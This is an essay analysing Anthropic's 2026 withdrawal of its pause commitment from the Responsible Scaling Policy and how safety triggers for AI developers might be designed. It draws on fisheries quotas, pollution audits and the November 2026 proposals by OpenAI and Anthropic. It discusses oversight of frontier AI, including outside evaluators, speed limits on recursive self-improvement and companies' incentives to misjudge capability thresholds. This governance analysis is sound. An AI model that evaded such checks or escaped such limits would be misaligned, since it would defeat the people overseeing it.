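Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, the best-known written promise of this kind, on 24 February 2026, before it had had to pause. Karnofsky, who led the revision, expressed regret in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had come to see the old policy as "binding oneself to the mast". Critics answered that Anthropic's own staff had described it to them that way.

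### What Anthropic had promised

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for a model's level. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 blog post critical of the commitment's withdrawal, reproduces the passage, which appeared in bold on the policy's second page.

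Before using the escape clause in METR's 2023 proposal, a developer had to try everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Besides openly admitting the danger, it had to keep testing its models and working with governments towards limits on every developer, including itself.

Anthropic's own exception was narrower at first. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the company would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version, from October 2024, replaced this with the broader marginal-risk clause that version 2.2 still contained. Unlike METR's clause, the new one didn't require Anthropic to try everything else first. It was in a footnote, so a reader could easily think that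 the promise was unconditional.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved most of the stricter ones for future models into its industry recommendations.

| Situation | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
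|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate and rivals are close behind | Pause | Weigh the risks against the benefits and publish the reasoning |
| Its safeguards are inadequate and it has a significant lead | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own, but admits the danger and lobbies for regulation | Weigh the risks against the benefits; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the comparison with rivals is a major reason to go ahead |
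| Every relevant rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one year, measured against the 2018–2024 pace.

If Anthropic delays because it is ahead, its lead shrinks during the delay. Suppose the nearest rival is eight months behind, and Anthropic thinks a three-month lead is too small to matter. It can then delay for about five months, however dangerous its model is. The promise to match careful rivals also requires strong evidence about all of them, so a single careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others to go first.

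Anthropic took on some new duties in exchange. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report, which also covers unreleased models that could pose significant extra risks. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and report whether it has met them, though it says the goals are not hard commitments.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April, version 3.1 added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, a change that Anthropic described in its update log as a minor clarification. Outsiders could not verify whether the company had strongly considered a pause. Later that month, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

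Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps the company's remaining promise, to delay during a significant lead, but changes what counts as highly capable. This was the second time in under five months that Anthropic had redefined the condition for that promise. Its models now qualify if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the overall rate of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. If AI tools sped up research but a chip shortage slowed it by as much, the overall rate would stay the same and Anthropic would not count this as a doubling.

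### Whether a lone pause helps anyone

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind would see a pause as an opportunity. He also thinks a developer that is winning can argue for a general slowdown more credibly than one that has dropped out.

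The argument for withdrawing the pause commitment is strongest when a rival is close and careless. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, and the old policy already had an exception for it. The new policy also removes the pause when the nearest rival is just as careful but can't prove it. Every developer can believe that it is more careful than the others. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes, concluded that a company that thinks the race goes better if it takes part can never decide to stop.

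A pause by one company could still do good if it persuaded governments to restrain everyone, but Karnofsky expects that in the grey zone such a pause would look like a false alarm and make it easier for rivals to raise money and recruit. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the new version that it had only a weak case for asking others to act because it was unsure whether its models had passed a threshold.

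Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal, and that a report in which a company admits unacceptable risk but defends a release will not get the same reaction. They are probably right that people take a warning more seriously when the speaker gives something up to make it. But a pause would show only that Anthropic was sincere, and a government that wanted proof of danger still wouldn't have it.

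Critics also object that Anthropic treats the political climate as something it can't influence. One of them, I.M.J. McInnis, suggested that its chief executive could help change that climate by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. A pause is also meant to stop Anthropic itself from endangering people, which doesn't depend on alarming anybody. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic might be right to pause alone in some future circumstances, and has written a private document about them, but he doesn't trust himself to define them well enough to make a promise.

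### When the response distorts the measurement

Karnofsky also reports that the promise was affecting how Anthropic judged its models. If it declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which could badly damage the company and, in his view, do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

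This can happen even when everyone is honest. In the earlier invented example, a mistaken pause meant a loss of 20, and pausing was better once the probability of danger passed about 17 percent. But the people who judge the threshold might expect a mistaken pause to mean a loss of 100, as much as proceeding with a dangerous model, because a rival would take their customers. They would then want the probability to exceed 50 percent before pausing. If the evidence put it at 30 percent, an outsider would say the model had crossed the threshold, while an insider would ask for more tests. If a mistaken pause would mean a loss of 300, the insider would want 75 percent. A harsher response can therefore make people less safe, because the people in charge become slower to find that the condition has been met.

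An obvious remedy is to have someone else do the measuring, as monitoring committees do for drug companies. Karnofsky also wants outside reviews, but says reviewers with no ties to Anthropic are hard to find. Its employees have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the work. He also worries that Anthropic could not answer an unreasonable reviewer in public without revealing secrets. Version 3.0 therefore requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create suitable reviewers by promising to work with them.

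Dropping the pause commitment relieves the pressure, but it also makes the measurement less useful, because Anthropic's leaders can now conclude that the risk is high and continue anyway. Governments, customers or staff may still react to the reports, as Karnofsky hopes. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but worried that, without definite thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never reach a point that set off an alarm.

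### Safeguards out of reach

Anthropic had left its safeguards for the most capable models largely undefined. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood that they would include protecting the models' weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar.

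He thinks the impossible target also discouraged people from trying. The effort to meet the ASL-3 standard had been urgent and focused, but staff preparing for the next level could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope for more time. He says a runner will likewise finish faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

A critic can reply that a promise not to build something until it is safe matters most when making it safe is hard, because Anthropic would never have needed to pause if the safeguards had been easy. Anthropic also cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, called SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, "currently not possible". But in its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic mostly asks for something close to SL4, the level below. The RAND finding doesn't show that SL4 is impossible, though Karnofsky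 may still be right that Anthropic couldn't reach it in time without a long pause.

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Openly dropping a commitment is at least easier for outsiders to notice than quietly redefining it to require little.

### Judging a change on its merits

Karnofsky wants people to ask whether a revision is good, without presuming that loosening a promise is bad. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he writes, not hard to change every policy for any reason. He warns that a badly chosen commitment can make staff follow its letter instead of its purpose, divert them from more useful work and turn people against safety measures in general. He also denies that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, pointing out that he began pushing for this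 revision a year before it appeared.

This is close to the view that a person should choose afresh when the time comes to act, and it leaves open who is qualified to tell good reasons from bad ones. Reputation also binds a company only if people mind when it breaks its word. If they judged only whether each change was sensible, a company could make promises freely and drop them whenever it had a respectable argument.

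The two sides are closer than this suggests. The blog post's author says essentially nobody thinks Anthropic should pause purely because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and is one of the company's harshest critics, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he wants the company held accountable for having made the promise. He thinks people should stop accepting the word "commitment" from Anthropic for anything it can revise, and the blog post's author suggests "intending" instead.

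### Who relied on the promise

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He can also point to a public exchange in which somebody complained that the policy's first version didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the text stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

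Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that Anthropic used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the revision, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He also wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company and many of its staff, himself included, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were, which he considers poor judgement. But he thought the policy was meant to help regulation, by showing that such rules could work in practice before governments made them law.

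Karnofsky has replied that he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who acted on it. There is good evidence that staff made strong claims, but much weaker evidence about what people would have done otherwise. The harm from relying on the commitment is also harder to repair than with an ordinary promise. A friend who is expecting a lift can release the driver, but an employee who turned down another job in 2023 can't go back and take it, and nobody can release Anthropic on behalf of everyone who stopped campaigning for a law.

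### A pressure that everyone expected

Lovely called it "extremely foreseeable" that Anthropic would be unable to keep its promises. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that people need to be able to rely on a commitment even when the environment is unfavourable. On this view, competition cannot be a reason to drop the pause commitment, because the commitment was meant to resist competitive pressure. METR and Anthropic had considered rivals from the start, as METR's escape clause and both of Anthropic's show.

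Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal for him. He wanted the policies to push companies to work harder on safeguards and to give governments something to turn into law. The policies date from a few months when strict regulation seemed most likely, just before an international summit on AI safety and an American executive order. He says that anyone extrapolating from that year would have expected a very different 2026. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, also said that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop.

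Anthropic foresaw the race but expected more help from governments. That is a good defence of having made the promise but a weaker defence of how staff described it, because Anthropic should have stated prominently that the promise depended on regulation arriving.

### Dropping the exit instead of using it

Anthropic could have kept the old policy until a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and then used its escape clause, which would have required it to acknowledge the danger from its own models as well as its rival's. Karnofsky considered this and thinks it would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for the old safeguards and another for the new roadmap. He also expected that nobody would react when Anthropic used the clause, and that other developers would learn that they could scrap a commitment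 as soon as it became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund add that the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it added little to the risk even when that wasn't true. They prefer an open revision, and the blog post's author agrees that announcing the change early showed more integrity than making it just before a release. But the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only in response to a rival. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can cross a threshold before its rivals without the safeguards it recommends for the industry, as long as a rival is close behind.

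Other companies may copy Anthropic's looser promise but not its new reports. Karnofsky accepts that flexibility to do the right thing is also "flexibility to do nothing", but he doesn't believe any leading developer would pause alone for long because a policy required it, so he sees little harm in saying so. The early record is mixed. In Zhu's comparison, Google DeepMind mostly strengthened its promises in its next revision, while xAI mostly weakened its promises. It isn't clear from either revision what the company would have done if Anthropic had kept its promise.

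The blog post's author promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic later paused for an extended period at significant expense. Later in 2026, Anthropic delayed new training for six weeks, which may or may not be long enough to count as an extended period.

### Whether a design flaw is new evidence

Karnofsky attributes the revision mainly to learning about flaws in the policy's design. He says it was not a response to high risk from current models, which he doesn't think exists, or to a recent discovery that regulation was unlikely, which he had known for some time. Anthropic's announcement gives more weight to the political climate, alongside the ambiguous tests and the difficulty of the higher safeguards. Karnofsky acknowledges that people inside the company give different accounts of what changed.

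A flaw can count as new evidence, as it can in German contract law, if it is a false assumption that nobody had reason to doubt. But a rule will usually look badly designed to someone when it stops them from doing what they want, so each claimed flaw needs checking.

The ambiguity of the tests has the best claim to count as new evidence, because Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be much clearer and learned otherwise by trying to apply them. This is a reason to change what happens when test results are unclear, perhaps by requiring safeguards when a model is suspected of crossing a threshold and a pause only when the evidence is stronger. It doesn't show that a pause would be wrong when the evidence is strong.

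The impossibility of the safeguards is less new. Karnofsky writes that when he first promoted these policies, he already thought that security against state attackers would be out of reach if powerful AI came soon. He assumed that companies would object to any requirement they couldn't meet, or that people would eventually "figure something out".

The pressure on Anthropic's assessments is new evidence about the people applying the rule rather than about the danger. If executives find that they are tempted to misjudge whether a threshold has been crossed, that confirms one of the reasons for binding them. The natural response is to have someone else make the judgement.

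To some extent, Anthropic corrected flaws that had made the policy too lax, since the new reports cover risks from models that the company uses internally but hasn't released. But the pause commitment became weaker in every situation in the table except the one where a rival had already passed the threshold.

### The four conditions applied

The four legal conditions for reopening a commitment assume two parties and a judge, but Anthropic made its promise to the public and released itself from it.

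Anthropic plainly foresaw careless rivals, and its escape clause already set out what it would do about them, but it did not foresee how ambiguous the tests would be. Government inaction is harder to classify, because Anthropic knew that governments might not act but thought they probably would. The *Rufo* standard sets no threshold for how likely a party must have thought a change was for it to count as anticipated.

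**Causation.** A lone pause is unattractive because other companies are racing, partly against Anthropic itself. By early 2026, the blog post's author considered Anthropic's models clearly at the frontier. Anthropic controls only its own speed, whereas the trawler company had chosen which boats to license. The legal tests give little guidance on a party that is one of several causes.

Anthropic published its reasons at length, and Williams and Freund, who began with a negative view of the change, came to see it more favourably after studying it. But the best evidence that the pause commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement is Karnofsky's own account, which outsiders can't check. The board made the decision in consultation with the Trust. Staff had seen drafts for at least three months, and some outsiders had private previews, but the public received the new policy only on the day it took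 effect, whereas treaty law requires advance notice.

Anthropic could have made a smaller change, such as keeping the pause for thresholds whose safeguards it could realistically meet, or letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund suggest other promises it could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level. If the problem was that some safeguards were unattainable, removing nearly the whole pause went much too far. But if Anthropic is right that pausing alone makes the world less safe whenever a less careful rival is close, a smaller change would have left that problem at every threshold where the pause still applied.

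## Writing a trigger that reopens only for good reasons

Anthropic's 2023 policy didn't specify which discoveries would justify changing it, so in 2026 the company and its critics had to argue about that as well as about the change. A developer can settle part of this argument in advance by listing the evidence that would reopen a trigger. This makes it harder to pass off an ordinary setback as a discovery. But any list will leave something out, and the trigger would still bind if the missing item turned out to be a good reason to reopen it. International fisheries managers have used such lists since before AI developers had safety frameworks.

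### Tuna quotas set by formula

At the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, governments used to bargain over how much bluefin tuna their fleets could catch. In 2006 the commission's scientists advised a limit of about 15,000 tonnes for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, but the governments agreed on 29,500. Two years later, reviewers working at the commission's own request called its management of the stock an international disgrace.

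A harvest rule replaces the bargaining with a formula. Scientists build many computer models of the stock, which differ on uncertain facts such as how fast the fish breed. They run each candidate formula through decades of simulated fishing in every model, and governments choose one that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. The formula then sets the catch limit from the latest survey results.

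A separate commission manages southern bluefin tuna. It adopted a formula in 2011, when scientists put the spawning stock at about 5 percent of its size before fishing began. The governments wanted a 70 percent chance of rebuilding it to 20 percent of that original size by 2035. The formula combined the catch rates of Japanese longline boats with counts of young tuna that observers made from aircraft off southern Australia. It set catch limits for three years at a time and could raise or lower them by at most 3,000 tonnes.

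The southern commission also wrote a protocol for exceptional circumstances, in which following the formula would be highly risky or inappropriate. Every year the scientists check whether anything has happened outside the range of conditions in which they tested the formula. Examples include a survey result that none of the simulations produced, missing data, and new knowledge that would noticeably change the simulations. They then judge how serious the problem is. A mild problem may need only more research. If the problem is serious, the formula's figure can become a ceiling when the danger is to the stock, or a floor when the danger is to the fishing industry. The governments make the final decision, but they have agreed not to use the protocol for small adjustments.

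This is a useful definition of new evidence because it doesn't depend on whether anyone was surprised. The formula already allows for a bad year for young fish, however dismaying, if the simulations included years as bad.

The southern commission has faced several such problems. Its scientists chose an earlier formula in 2005, but the next year a review of Japanese fish markets suggested that boats had for years caught far more tuna than anyone had reported. The simulations relied on the reported catches, so the commission shelved that formula and had its scientists test new ones. In 2014 the scientists warned that the unreported catches in some of their scenarios would be exceptional if they were real, but nobody knew whether they were. The commission kept the formula's limit while it looked for better estimates, and later reserved about 300 tonnes of the limit to cover fishing by countries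 outside the agreement. After the aerial survey ended in 2017, the governments replaced the formula rather than going back to bargaining. The new one, adopted in 2019, estimates the number of young fish from DNA samples.

The annual limit rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 for 2024–2026. By 2020 scientists put the stock at about 20 percent of its original size, 15 years ahead of schedule, though earlier quota cuts and better policing of catches also helped. Governments have found the formula easy to obey because none of its limits up to 2026 was lower than the one before. The Atlantic commission adopted its own formula in 2022 and a protocol for exceptional circumstances in 2023, and its limits have also held steady or risen. Neither formula has yet required a deep cut, which would be a much harder test of whether governments will obey.

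AI developers can't simulate a dangerous model the way scientists simulate a fish stock. But when a developer writes a trigger, it could record the range of possibilities it considered, including how far wrong its tests might be and how rivals might behave. If a later event falls within that range, the trigger should hold.

### Loosening more slowly than tightening

A developer could let its head of safety tighten a trigger on the same day but require the board and an outside body to approve any loosening. This guards against gradual weakening, and it makes sense when leaving a trigger too strict for a month does less harm than leaving it too loose. The Atlantic tuna formula has a similar bias, since it can lower a limit by a larger percentage than it can raise one.

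When a trigger is harder to loosen than to tighten, mistaken restrictions accumulate. Staff may also hesitate to try a new precaution if they know how hard it will be to remove. A developer can reduce this problem by letting staff introduce a precaution as a trial with an end date. Someone also has to decide whether a change tightens or loosens the trigger, which may be unclear when a developer replaces one test with another. Treating unclear changes as loosening prevents disguised relaxations but slows real improvements.

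A waiting period between changing a rule and relying on the change guards against a different abuse, in which people rewrite the rule to suit a decision they are about to make. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election to the House of Representatives, so members who vote for a rise don't know whether they will be there to receive it. A 30-day wait would do little to stop an AI developer from loosening a trigger for a model it had nearly finished. With a six-month wait, the people changing the rule might not know which model would benefit, or whether a rival would be ahead by then.

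A long wait also keeps a bad rule in force after everyone recognises that it is bad. If a required safeguard turns out to leak users' data, the developer needs to replace it that week. An emergency route would allow this, provided someone outside the company had to agree that there was an emergency.

Waiting is useful only if outsiders can see what will change. California accepts a justification published after the change, and Zhu argues that the law should instead require a list of every changed commitment. The old text also has to remain available. Anthropic's compliance document for California has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but the portal that hosts it no longer offers the three earlier ones, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

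### Responses that expire

A restriction that lapses unless somebody renews it is less likely to outlive its purpose, because the people who want to keep it have to look at the evidence again and say why. But renewal can become a habit, as it did with Congress's moratorium on a saccharin ban.

Expiry also rewards delay, because a company that wants a pause to end can hand over test results slowly and wait for the date. This is especially dangerous if the company would then publish a model's weights. One solution is to extend the response automatically for as long as the company is holding up the review. Another is to let only the most expensive measures expire. For example, a halt to training might lapse after 90 days, while the model's security measures stay in place until someone shows they are unnecessary.

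### Who measures and who decides

Good experimental evidence supports separating the people who measure from the people who bear the consequences. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants as breaking the limit on airborne particles. Independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent.

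The researchers then changed the system for a random half of the plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sending engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. AI developers that choose and pay their own evaluators have a system much like Gujarat's old one. A shared fund could pay for testing, but evaluators would still need access to secret models, which developers can't easily give to randomly assigned outsiders.

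Measuring honestly is of little use if the company can ignore the result, so someone outside the company may also need to make the decision. Clinical trials appoint data monitoring committees partly for this reason, though the committees only advise. A decision-maker with no stake in a release will usually know less about the model than the people who built it. She may also be too cautious, since the public would blame her for a disaster but probably not for a cure that arrived a year late. Requiring her to publish an estimate of the benefits lost or delayed by a restriction would make needless caution easier to see.

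### What rivals do

A marginal-risk clause spares a developer pointless sacrifices but ties the developer's standards to those of its least careful rival. A safer version would suspend only the safeguards that the rival's release had made useless, require an outsider to confirm this, and restore those safeguards once the rival fixed its own.

Developers can also make a promise that takes effect only when others join. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, describes Anthropic's offer to slow down if all its rivals did as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed only 55 countries to ratify it, including industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of the industrial group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. It therefore took effect in 2005 even though the United States had refused to join. The drawback of such a rule is that it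 may leave out the largest competitor.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed triggers for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before its model passed each of a series of thresholds.

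This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive test would leave the limit in place. The grounds for raising a limit are less clear. Confidence may grow because the evidence has improved, or only because nothing has gone wrong lately, and OpenAI doesn't specify whose confidence would count. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

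Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested something more concrete. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that he wanted developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold. A developer would then know in advance what evidence it had to provide.

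OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ].

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. But perplexity also depends on how text is divided into tokens, which varies between developers. Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 8. A second model that assigns the whole passage the same probability but divides it into 1,250 tokens would have a perplexity of about 5.3. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

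The other problems would remain. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. The company also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors without people), and pacing the frontier. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for when that would be.

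The speed limit is his most definite trigger. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that developers would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The wait would begin without anyone having to find the model dangerous, and it would end unless a government agency extended it.

Such a wait has a larger effect as development gets faster. Suppose four successive models would take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days to develop because each speeds up work on the next, and that this work can't start until the wait is over. A 75-day wait would make the first step about 60 percent longer and the last six times as long. The real effect would be smaller, since developers could keep using older models during the wait. They might also avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several small ones, none of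 which counted as much more capable.

Amodei's last principle, from November, would let the authorities block training or deployment of a model above a capability threshold if its safeguards were not good enough for its abilities. The developer would no longer make the final decision. Tech Trenches contrasts this with a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The government would have lost if the evidence was unclear, whereas under Amodei's principle a developer that couldn't meet the standard would have to wait.

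In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but asks who would audit them, and doubts that any specification would be hard for a determined company to game. He also reports that embedded evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

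Anthropic has started a voluntary version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable, although safety research can continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them without breaking its word.

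The blog Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and that nobody outside the company is known to check the 14 days. It also objects to the lack of outside checks on the company's six-week training delay, since no outsider saw the original start date. It concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. An embedded evaluator could check the 14 days by inspecting a log of every job that used the new model.

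### A biology threshold and a later study

In a hypothetical case that combines these choices, a developer tests its models with 400 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Trained biologists score 60 percent on average. If a model scores at least that high, the developer may offer it only to vetted laboratories, must protect the model's weights to a stated standard, and must stop training a more capable successor for 90 days. An outside evaluator runs the test and reports that a new model has scored 68 percent. The restrictions start that day, and the developer can dispute the result but must comply in the meantime.

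On day 60 a university group publishes a study showing that many of the questions had been available online. When the group reworded them, similar models scored about 15 points lower. If the new model lost as much, it would score 53, well below the biologists. The developer asks to reopen the trigger, and the restrictions remain while an outside panel considers the request.

The panel has 14 days to decide whether the study is a kind of evidence listed in the trigger. It also asks who paid for the study and whether the group fixed its method beforehand. The drafters foresaw that test questions might leak and specified that the response would be a new test, not a release. If the developer had argued instead that no written test can measure this danger, it would have been asking for a new rule, which requires approval from both the board and the panel, then a six-month wait.

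The 15-point drop may have occurred only because the reworded questions are harder, so the evaluator has specialists write 400 new questions and gives them to the model and to a new group of biologists. With 400 questions, chance can easily shift the model's score by 5 points in either direction. The trigger therefore allows the restrictions to be loosened only if the model scores at least 5 points below the biologists, although matching them was enough to start the restrictions.

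The halt to training would expire on day 90, while the evaluator is still preparing the new test. The panel can renew the halt once, for 60 days, and does so. The results arrive on day 120.

| Biologists' average | Model's score | What the trigger requires |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 51 | Loosen in stages |
| 58 | 55 | Keep the restrictions and look for better evidence |
| 50 | 51 | Keep the restrictions, because the new questions were harder for everyone |

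Suppose the events in the first row occur. The panel confirms the result a week later, and the developer publishes an itemised account of what will change. On day 157, after 30 days for objections, it opens the model to ordinary users through its own service, where it can still withdraw access, and keeps the weights protected. If the university group was right, those users waited 97 days after the study for a model that was already safe to use.

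Some designers would think that too long. They might drop the 30 days for objections, because replacing leaked questions carries out the trigger as written. They might also let the developer widen access as soon as an independent study appeared, since the developer could reverse that step. Others would reply that a malicious user needs only a few days with the model to get dangerous instructions, and would still have them after the developer withdrew access.

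Designers would also disagree about what the developer could do if a rival released a similar model without safeguards on day 100. One designer might let the developer drop its own safeguards at once. Another might first require the developer to show that a second unguarded model would give attackers no additional help, such as a way to check the first model's instructions for mistakes.

If the study had found that the test understated the danger, the developer could have tightened the restrictions that day without asking the panel. Some designers would make this tightening expire after a month unless somebody confirmed the finding, because a rival might sponsor an alarming study to slow the developer down.

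The second row of the table is the hardest to write a rule for. The model scores slightly below the biologists, and another test may produce the same result. One designer would keep the restrictions until the evidence improved, however long that took. Another would lift some of them after two inconclusive tests, because otherwise a flawed test could keep a useful model from the public for years. Adding questions to the test could narrow the uncertainty about the score, but the designers would still disagree about how much danger a given score represents and how much harm a mistaken release would do.
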